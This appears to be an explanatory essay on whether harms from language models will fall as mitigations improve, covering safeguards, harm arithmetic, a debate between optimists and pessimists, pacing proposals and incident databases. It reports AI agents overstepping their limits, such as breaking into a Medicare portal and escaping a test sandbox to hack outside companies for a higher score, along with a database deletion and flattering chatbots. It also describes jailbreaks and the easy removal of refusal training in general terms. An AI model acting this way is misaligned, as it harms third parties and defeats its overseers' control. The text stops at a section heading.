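# Will harms from language models diminish as mitigations improve?

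## What would it mean for harm from language models to fall?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of writing and code, then trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Companies offer language models to the public mostly as chatbots and agents. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answers questions in a chat window. An agent uses the same kind of model to browse websites, run programs and edit files, often for many steps without a person approving each one.

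Some people expect the harms of language models to shrink as developers fix faults and as laws and habits adapt. Others expect more capable models and new kinds of misuse to outpace the fixes. The two groups are often arguing about different quantities. "Harm will fall" can mean at least four things, and one can be true while another is false.

### Error, misuse and unwanted conduct

Harm from error happens when someone asks a question in good faith, gets a bad answer and acts on it. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a 60-year-old man who worried about table salt and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months and ended up in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations from bromism, or bromide poisoning. But his doctors could not verify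 his exchange with the chatbot, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*.

Harm from misuse starts with someone who wants the harmful result, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write phishing emails. The most serious misuse that developers plan for is help with weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of research, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger protections on new models that year because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Those protections were a precaution against possible harm, which is a different kind of evidence from a case in which someone was hurt.

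In the remaining kind of harm, the model takes an action that nobody authorised, even though nobody asked for anything bad. In June 2026 OpenAI's research team used an agent to gather information on public spending on medicines. The agent tried one technique after another and got into non-public files on an Australian government site, the Medicare Statistics Portal, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). By late September investigators had found no evidence that it had reached personal information. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to a general mailbox. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, so no customer was involved. But agents that customers use can also do damage. The coding tool Cursor wiped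 a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026).

Some cases are hard to classify, such as the wiped database, which could count as an error or as unwanted conduct. The distinction still matters because different remedies work on each kind of harm. Better medical knowledge in the model would have helped the man with the salt, but it does nothing to stop a poisoner and may help one. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can hinder a poisoner, but it would not have helped the man, because his request did not look dangerous.

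### What stands between a model and a harm

A mitigation is anything that lowers the chance or the damage of a harm. Roughly in the order in which they act, the main ones are these:

1. Developers choose the training data. They can remove texts on weapons development, for example, so that the model never acquires the ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the catch: the biology that helps with vaccines also helps with pathogens, and a model may assemble a dangerous method out of harmless parts.
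2. They train the model to refuse. The model learns from examples of declined requests, and from people's ratings of its answers.
3. They put filters on inputs and outputs. These are separate programs, often language models themselves, that scan a request or a reply and can block it.
4. They monitor accounts and ban some of them. A pattern spread over fifty conversations can give away a purpose that no single message reveals.
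5. They limit access. A developer can reserve an ability for users whose identity it has checked, release a model in stages, or confine an agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.
6. Legislatures pass laws, and courts decide who is liable. After the Medicare breach Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered an urgent review that covers possible police and legislative responses.
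7. The owners of vulnerable systems repair them, so that the next intruder, human or not, finds the hole closed.
8. People change their habits. They learn to check what a chatbot tells them, as OpenAI's terms of use already instruct them to.

The measures up to and including limited access are safeguards, meaning technical mitigations that the developer builds into the model or the service around it. Law, repair and habit come from society at large, and they also work against harms that don't involve AI.

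Developers combine safeguards because each one misses some harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues call this defence-in-depth, meaning that if one layer fails, another may still work. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were unrelated, together they would let through one in a thousand. But the misses are probably related, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model has a better than average chance of getting past a filter built on a similar model.

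A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The user might rephrase the request, break it into innocent-looking steps, or put it in a different context. Jailbreaks are possible because refusal training changes how a model uses its abilities but doesn't remove them.

How many safeguards apply depends on how the developer releases the model. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's output. The developer's filters, account bans and access limits are part of the service, so they don't apply to someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it still applies, but it is easy to remove. The Frontier Model Forum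 reports that further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough. After the weights are released, the remaining safeguards are mostly the developer's original choice of training data and any protections that society adopts itself.

### Counting harm

For harm from error, and for most unwanted conduct, a simple product gives the total:

total harm = number of uses × failure rate × average damage per failure

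The failure rate is the share of uses in which the model produces a harmful result. Even a very low rate can produce many harmful results because the number of uses is so large. By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which summarises a study by OpenAI and academic researchers. If, for illustration, one message in a million led to harm, there would be 18,000 harmful results a week. Halving that rate would be impressive but would still leave 9,000 a week.

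The number of uses also grows. OpenAI (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million in October 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion the following September, an increase of about half in under a year. If each person used the service as much as before and the average failure did as much damage, the failure rate had to fall by a third to hold total harm steady, because 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. The table shows other cases, with October 2025 set to 1 and average damage held constant.

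| Case | Users | Use per person | Failure rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| September 2026, failure rate unchanged | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Failure rate down by a third | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Failure rate halved | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Failure rate halved, use per person doubled | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

So halving the failure rate cuts the total by a quarter if people's use stays constant, but if their use doubles, the total rises by half. The doubling is hypothetical, but constant use is probably less realistic, because the study that eDiscovery Today summarises found that existing users sent more messages over time.

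The user figures are imprecise. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that someone with two accounts, or someone who visits without logging in from two devices, may be counted twice. This matters little here because the calculation uses only the ratio of the two figures, which stays the same if double-counting inflated both by the same proportion. The ratio would be wrong if OpenAI changed its counting method between the two figures, and it is unclear when the company began to include visitors who are not logged in.

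Average damage is the hardest term to pin down, partly because it covers such different harms. In 2025, Australian academics found invented references in a $439,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for the government. Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI and gave a partial refund (AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* lists the case). An invented reference and bad advice about salt may both begin as a false statement from a chatbot, but the references led to a refund and embarrassment for a firm, while the advice put a man in hospital.

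The average harm per failure can also rise as companies move from chatbots to agents. A chatbot's mistake hurts someone only if a person acts on it. In the bromide case, somebody might have caught the mistake at any point over three months, while the company whose database was wiped had nine seconds. A developer could therefore cut its model's failure rate without reducing total harm, because customers had begun to trust the model with more.

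Misuse needs a different version of the formula:

total harm from misuse = number of attempts × share that succeed × average damage per success

The number of attempts need not track the number of users, because a few determined people can make thousands of attempts and people who fail can try again. The success rate per attempt therefore understates the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that developers' figures for the success rate of prompt injection (inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards) have been falling slightly, yet attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that would correspond to only about 7% per try, but the 50% figure is closer to what a patient attacker experiences.

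Safeguards also affect the number of attempts. When a closed model becomes harder to jailbreak, some would-be misusers give up, which is a real gain. Others switch to an open-weight model, where the closed model's developer can no longer see them. In both cases, the developer could accurately report a lower success rate for attacks on its model. Counts of reported incidents don't settle whether harm has fallen either, because they depend on how many people are looking as well as on how much goes wrong.

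### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that harm from language models will fall may mean any of the following:

- The failure rate will fall, so that each use is less likely to go wrong.
- Total harm will fall.
- Harm will fall relative to benefit.
- The worst possible harm will become less likely.

The bottom row of the table shows that total harm can rise while the failure rate and harm relative to benefit both fall. In that row, uses triple, the failure rate halves, and total harm rises by half. If each use brings the same benefit as before, total benefit triples, so harm relative to benefit halves. A company could call that year a clear improvement and a hospital that treats the casualties could call it a clear deterioration without either getting a fact wrong.

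Total harm can also fall while harm relative to benefit rises. If a developer were so cautious about its training data that total harm fell by a tenth but the model's usefulness fell by a third, harm relative to benefit would rise by about 35%. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all knowledge with both good and bad uses would severely degrade models for legitimate work in science, medicine and security. Another weakness of a ratio is that it lets one person's gain offset another's loss. For example, Services Australia, the agency whose network hosts the Medicare portal, had not asked for the research that led OpenAI's agent into its files.

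The chance of the worst possible harm is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a steady decline in everyday failures is almost no evidence about it, and one rare disaster could outweigh years of that decline. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) offer a good way to see this difference. They want developers to test each model twice, once in a version that refuses nothing, to learn what it can do, and once with its safeguards on, to learn what it will do for an ordinary user. There are then four possible combinations, depending on whether the model has dangerous abilities and whether it refuses reliably.

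A newer model can give far fewer harmful replies per request than an older one and still enable more harm when its safeguards fail. An older model that lacks dangerous abilities may comply with many harmful requests yet give little help with large-scale damage. Its successor has dangerous abilities and refuses almost every time, but anyone who finds a working jailbreak, steals the weights or retrains the model through a service that allows it can use those abilities. Bowen and colleagues would accept such a model behind a restricted service but would not have its developer release the weights. They also caution that testing a model with its safeguards on gives only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do, since nobody can try every jailbreak in advance.

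A developer might also make the worst outcome less likely while everyday failures increase. For example, it could assign its best people to build a filter for questions about pathogens, and release a model in the same month that gives worse advice about dietary salt.

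## What is the argument on each side?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that mitigations will keep up. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, and think people can stay in control of it through ordinary engineering and regulation.

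In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society can respond to the harms of AI as it has to those of other powerful technologies, without drastic intervention. They still warn of job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of social trust, so they are not calling AI harmless or predicting that total harm will fall.

### Why fixes might keep pace

Their case, put as an argument, has four premises:

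1. When many people use a model, its faults come to light, and the developer has commercial and legal reasons to fix them.
2. Organisations adopt AI slowly enough for laws and institutions to adjust.
3. Defenders get the same tools as attackers, and often have better access to the systems at risk.
4. Where a developer can't stop a harmful use inside the model, someone else can stop it further along.

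Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of companies having reasons to fix faults is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think that attitudes to safety caused these outcomes. That is plausible, but a handful of companies is a small sample. Chatbot developers can react quickly too. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, recalls in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025) that OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that agreed with just about anything, and withdrew it after a weekend.

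But the incentive depends on people being able to trace the harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor give an example where they often can't. Everyone knows whose car crashed, but when someone who uses social media is miserable, even researchers can't agree on the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces and regulators have both handled social media badly, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. The company whose database Cursor wiped knew at once what had happened, while the doctors who treated the man with bromism could not verify what ChatGPT had told him. Harm from misuse is even harder to trace, because the victim of a phishing email is not the developer's customer and doesn't know which model wrote it.

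The premise about slow adoption rests on a distinction between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work. Only the first can happen quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason. The company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

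In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative adopters, but the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use bypassed institutions, since a doctor can open a chatbot without the hospital's approval.

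Both sets of figures can be true, because one counts people and the other counts hours. Exposure to harm depends on the number of consequential uses, which neither quite measures. A doctor who checks one doubtful prescription a week with a chatbot adds almost nothing to the hours, but that prescription may be the doctor's most important decision of the week. Consequential uses have probably grown faster than the caution of hospital boards would suggest.

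Slow adoption also helps only if harm comes after adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor put this at the core of their thesis in a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not while developers build it. Events in 2026 count against this. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal during internal training and evaluation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that other agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No hospital, bank or ministry had to adopt the agents first. If a test that can reach the internet counts as deployment, then deployment starts before any outside institution has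 had a chance to adjust.

Institutions may be too slow even for gradual adoption. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that political institutions move far more slowly than AI, noting that models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI developers. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, calling the slow pace of regulation a problem even if adoption never speeds up.

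Their optimism about defenders comes mostly from computer security, where a company can search its own software for flaws before an attacker does. Google found security flaws more effectively by adding language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and that although anyone could download them, defenders could make better use of them because they had deeper access to their own systems. If developers trained models to refuse to look for flaws, defenders would lose that help, while determined attackers would train their own models.

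Access to a tool is little use without staff to run it. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the under-defended. An attacker can choose the weakest of these and try repeatedly. Carlini describes CyberGym, a test of about a thousand programs with known flaws. The best model found roughly 13% of the flaws when the test came out in 2025, and later that year Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 66% with thirty attempts at each. Carlini considers thirty attempts a fair measure because an attacker can tell immediately whether an attack has worked. Defenders can also make thirty attempts, but they then have to repair the flaws they find.

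The remaining premise, that someone can stop harm at a later stage, follows from a pessimistic view of model safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor call refusal training "extremely brittle" as a defence against misuse and doubt that anyone can fix it, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model lacks. A phishing attack involves looking up employees on social media, choosing targets, writing a persuasive email and using stolen passwords. A model asked only to write the email can't tell whether the request comes from a fraudster or a marketer. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training are better placed to stop the attack, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the email. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

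Alexander thinks such defences would fail against a sufficiently capable AI. He cites the computer scientist James Mickens, who jokingly divides all security problems into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password protects people from ordinary criminals, but nothing protects them from a determined intelligence agency. Alexander argues that a hostile superintelligence would be more like the agency, so the priority should be to avoid building one. The two sides also disagree about persuasion, which affects how much staff training can help. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, while Alexander sees no reason why AI's persuasive ability should stop at the human level.

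Downstream defences, Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer to phishing, also can't stop some everyday harms that don't involve superintelligence. A phishing email passes through a mail server, which can filter it, but a chatbot's reply to a person in distress goes straight to that person. Carlini describes a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide, which alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. The obvious places to intervene against this kind of harm are the model and the service around it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that, since their argument about downstream defences concerns misuse and they credit training with reducing harmful outputs.

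### The condition attached to the optimistic case

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect these defences to appear by themselves. They write in a 2026 essay that they "don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default". They recall a time when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and think it plausible that government action could have reduced the damage.

They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harm, whatever its source. This includes AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and schools, rewards for people who report flaws in software outside the technology industry, and better screening of DNA orders. They call the US government's record so far "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the president can restrict an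 AI company almost alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* that harms will diminish depends on someone paying for the defences, and anyone who cites it as a simple forecast leaves out that condition. If nobody pays, their reasoning implies a rough transition.

### Why harms might outrun the fixes

The opposing case comes from several writers, and no single one of them defends all of it. Its premises are:

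1. Some harms happen because models work, so better models make them worse.
2. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.
3. Each fix covers one kind of misuse, and there are very many kinds.
4. New abilities bring harms that nobody planned for.
5. Competition rewards companies that release early.

Carlini develops the point about models that work, using a grid from Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*. The grid sorts technology by whether it works and whether it does harm. Software that claims to recognise criminals from their faces is harmful because it doesn't work. Carlini is concerned with harmful technology that works. Following someone around a city used to take at least a few people, which limited how many residents a government could watch, but a model can read the data on everyone and write the reports. Criminals who broke into a computer used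 to encrypt the files and demand a ransom. A model can instead read every file, find evidence of an affair or a false CV, and use it to write a blackmail letter. According to Carlini, malware had begun to do this by November 2025.

In such cases the model does what its user wants, so improving its accuracy increases the damage. Carlini's list also includes a malfunction, the deletion of a production database. He writes that he doesn't know whether the benefits of language models outweigh the harms.

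Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that these harms matter. If AI is normal technology, they argue, harms from people and organisations pursuing their own interests are far more important than catastrophic ones. They would reply that a mitigation doesn't have to change the model, since a law can forbid mass surveillance however good the software becomes. That reply is weaker when the government that would have to pass the law is the one doing the surveillance.

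Few dispute that attackers can adopt AI quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital that wants an AI security tool has to find the money, approve the purchase and train its staff, while a criminal can download an open-weight model in an evening. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. That leaves a short adaptation buffer, which is the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its wide availability to people who would misuse it.

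They answer that knowledge is only one part of an attack. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. This is a good reply for biology but a much weaker one for fraud and extortion, where nearly every step happens on a computer.

The long tail of misuse consists of many kinds of misuse, each too rare or too new to have its own fix. Carlini notes that Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers on all or most of their traffic to catch attempts to make biological weapons. These classifiers are worth having, but they don't catch blackmail letters, and adding one for blackmail would still leave the next new kind of misuse undetected.

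A toy calculation shows how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of misuse, and that the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common, the hundredth a hundredth as frequent, and so on. Suppose also that a filter stops every case of the kind it targets.

| Kinds with their own filter | Share of all cases stopped |
|---|---|
| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

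The first ten filters stop about 4% of cases each, on average. The last 900 stop about 0.03% each, and few developers would think that worth the effort. Real misuse may be more or less concentrated than this. The list also grows beyond 1,000, because people find new uses for each new ability.

Optimists can answer better by pointing out that many mitigations are general than by promising more filters. Banning an account stops everything its owner was doing with it, fraud is illegal whatever method the fraudster used, and a backup restores a hospital's files after any kind of attack. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the variety of misuse as a reason to rely less on the model and more on defences around it. Both sides therefore accept that fixing models one category at a time will leave gaps, but they disagree about how much of the remaining misuse general defences can catch. That depends on how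 much damage the misuse does as well as how often it occurs, because the rare kinds could be mostly minor or could include the most harmful.

The journalist Derek Thompson worries about abilities that AI doesn't have yet. Thompson calls *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best pieces of writing on AI, but asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) what happens if it is wrong. His concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build successively better models. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has put the chance of reaching that threshold by 2028 at 60%. Thompson contrasts AI with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson considers AI abnormal partly because its risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers, and he thinks this justifies rules that stop companies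 from selling products that are too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede some of this. In their guide, they acknowledge that AI companions and "AI psychosis" (delusions fed by a flattering chatbot) took most observers by surprise, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted had not materialised. They also note that the predictions Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the very rapid AI progress scenario *AI 2027*, made in 2021 turned out "eerily accurate" about the technology but not about its social effects. If even good forecasters can't foresee the harms, a list of prohibited abilities will miss some of them, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should prepare to adapt to surprises in general.

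That conclusion assumes a surprise leaves time to adapt. Alexander expects self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce a profound jump in what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system, such as the need to test it in the real world. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, as a "speculative" risk, since nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. Alexander compares this view to early March 2020, when some people thought a coronavirus pandemic too uncertain to worry about. He argues that being very unsure whether something is safe is no reason to act as if it were. This is a fair criticism of anyone who would ignore the risk, but it applies less to Narayanan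 and Kapoor, who propose early-warning systems and stronger defences that would help whichever side is right. However, adapting afterwards would not help with an irreversible disaster.

Competition might undermine the response even to harms that everyone foresees. Alexander's example is an untested update that turned Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, into a self-declared "MechaHitler". Unlike Cruise, Grok soon came back after its company took it down, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

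Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut corners on safety are common in the history of industry, and that they end once regulation makes companies bear the cost. Amodei adds a market mechanism he calls a "Race to the Top", in which recruits tell rival companies which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and the rivals take more interest in that practice. Both effects may be real, but the first depends on regulation. Legislation in the United States has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), although this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

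### Could developers slow down instead?

Some people in the AI companies would rather slow progress than rely on mitigations to match its current pace. If defenders deal with new abilities one at a time and need six months for each, they fall further behind when an ability arrives every four months but keep up when one arrives every seven.

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Within days it had 1,324 signatures by Willison's (2026) count, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out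 that they want the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier. After that incident, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" around new capabilities.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He followed this in November with an outline for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its five principles are:

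- risk assessments, which the law would require
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who assess a company from the inside with access like an employee's
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the most advanced models

He still opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The legal speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

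David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects the whole approach. In September he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) describes the suspicion behind that charge, that the leading companies may want rules that strengthen their position and keep new competitors out.

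Sacks has a point that companies don't need permission to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models (Fortune, 2026). But both were reportedly working on more powerful models at the time. The signatories answer that competitive pressure keeps any one company, or country, from slowing down alone. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation, since it accepts 14 days for itself and proposes 60 to 90 for everyone. They don't rule out Sacks's explanation, because a company seeking an advantage might choose the same figures. The charge of capture probably fits some of the five principles better than others. Audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb more easily than small ones, whereas a waiting period for the most advanced models falls mainly on the companies that have them.

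In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) raises a different objection. He agrees that the commercial race is dangerous and that regulation shapes what companies do, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's argument is about who should set the pace, so someone could accept it and still want a slower pace.

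Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions tend to escalate. They oppose nonproliferation, a policy of keeping a dangerous ability out of most people's hands, because capable models spread within months and holding them back would take increasingly strict controls. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Amodei's plan would restrict activity before harm occurs, but it would go through Congress. Whether it burdens people who are not directly responsible depends on the harm, since a developer is directly responsible when its own agent breaks into another company during a test, but only indirectly when a stranger uses its model for phishing.

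Kapoor and Narayanan see some value in delay, because evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. But if delay gains only a few months, they think the urgent task is to use those months to build resilience, since delay alone would not repair a hospital's software.

Much of the disagreement is about facts that someone could measure:

| Factual disagreement | Evidence that would bear on it |
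|---|---|
| Do developers fix harms that are hard to trace to them? | Time from first report to fix, for traceable and untraceable harms |
| Is AI entering high-stakes work slowly? | Counts of consequential uses in medicine, law and government, and of the errors that get through |
| Do defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do? | Time from finding a flaw to repairing it, in hospitals and schools as well as software companies |
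| How much warning do defenders get? | Time until open-weight models match the dangerous abilities of the best closed ones |
| Can general defences handle the long tail of misuse? | Tests with kinds of misuse that the designers of the defences did not have in mind |
| Do more capable models bring harms that nobody foresaw? | Past forecasts of harm, compared with what happened |
| Does competition cut safety work short? | Time spent on testing before release, and how often a bad result delays a launch |
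| Would a slower pace reduce harm? | What defenders managed to repair during past delays |

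## Do rising incident counts show that harm is rising?

The most widely available statistics on harm from AI come from two public collections of news stories, and both show a steep rise. Editors and volunteers have kept the AI Incident Database since 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, the database had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326.

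These figures count problems with AI that the press reported and that an editor or a program then selected, so they don't measure harm and don't support the pessimists.

### How a case enters the record

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm, or near-harm, to people, property or the environment, so an unproven claim in a lawsuit can qualify. Anyone can submit a case. But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors had sent in about five of every six submissions, and that most contributors submit cases they happen to read about. Human editors then decide which cases to admit.

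The OECD uses software to sort news events, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label about 1,000 AI-related events a day as incidents, hazards or neither. An event is an incident if it has led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to one of these.

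The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a case that returns to the news later will probably be counted again, which can inflate the totals a lot. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

Hazards are an even looser category than incidents. By mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, including a speech by China's minister of state security about foreign spies using AI. Two hazard entries dated September 12 cover Amodei and Altman's call to slow AI development, although the call was a proposal to reduce risk. The peak of 435 does not include hazards.

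### Why the counts are not harm rates

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities, which can be written as a product:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the record

Neither collection measures exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm, such as conversations with a chatbot or miles in a self-driving car. Suppose that use of AI doubled between 2024 and 2025. If the database captured the same share of harms in both years, a 55% rise in incidents would mean that harm per use had fallen by about 22%. If that share had halved, the same rise in incidents would mean that harm per use had risen by 55%.

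Nobody knows whether the share of incidents that get reported is rising or falling. More interest in AI brings more journalists to the subject, but an invented reference that made headlines in 2023 may not be news in 2026. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that growing underreporting is the larger effect. The OECD notes on its monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is only weakly reassuring, because a year of big product launches and stock market stories would lower incidents' share of the news even if just as many people got hurt.

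Press attention also favours some harms over others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, says that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a reportable event. People also seldom report controls that worked, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026).

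The number of reports a database adds in a period can also differ from the number of incidents that happened in it. The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022, which it attributes to a limit on data collection, not to a real decline. It added 148 entries between May and July 2026, 37% more than the 108 in Atherton's roundup for the three months to the end of January. But Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that editors add entries after the event, sometimes long after, so the increase may not reflect a rise in harm over that time. The May to July entries include the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams in Maryland, which happened in June 2021.

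Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Fake videos around an election there had prompted Atherton to work backwards through local news for cases that the foreign press had missed. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a country, at a company or over the three months. Although his search improved the database as an archive, it made the quarterly total less useful as a statistic, because a similar search in any other small country might well have turned up another fifteen cases.

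Many of the entries are not about language models. Eleven in the same batch involve robotaxis, and others involve face recognition, delivery robots and rent-setting software. The three groups closest to language models cover chatbots, agents and hacking, and errors in formal records such as false citations in court. Together they make up 41 of the 148 entries. Some of the 27 scam entries probably involved a language model too, but many describe cloned voices or faked video.

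Each entry also counts as one incident, whatever its size. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models counts the same as Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users, or the withdrawal of a photography prize in Inner Mongolia because the winning picture was apparently AI-generated.

### Can language models grade the cases?

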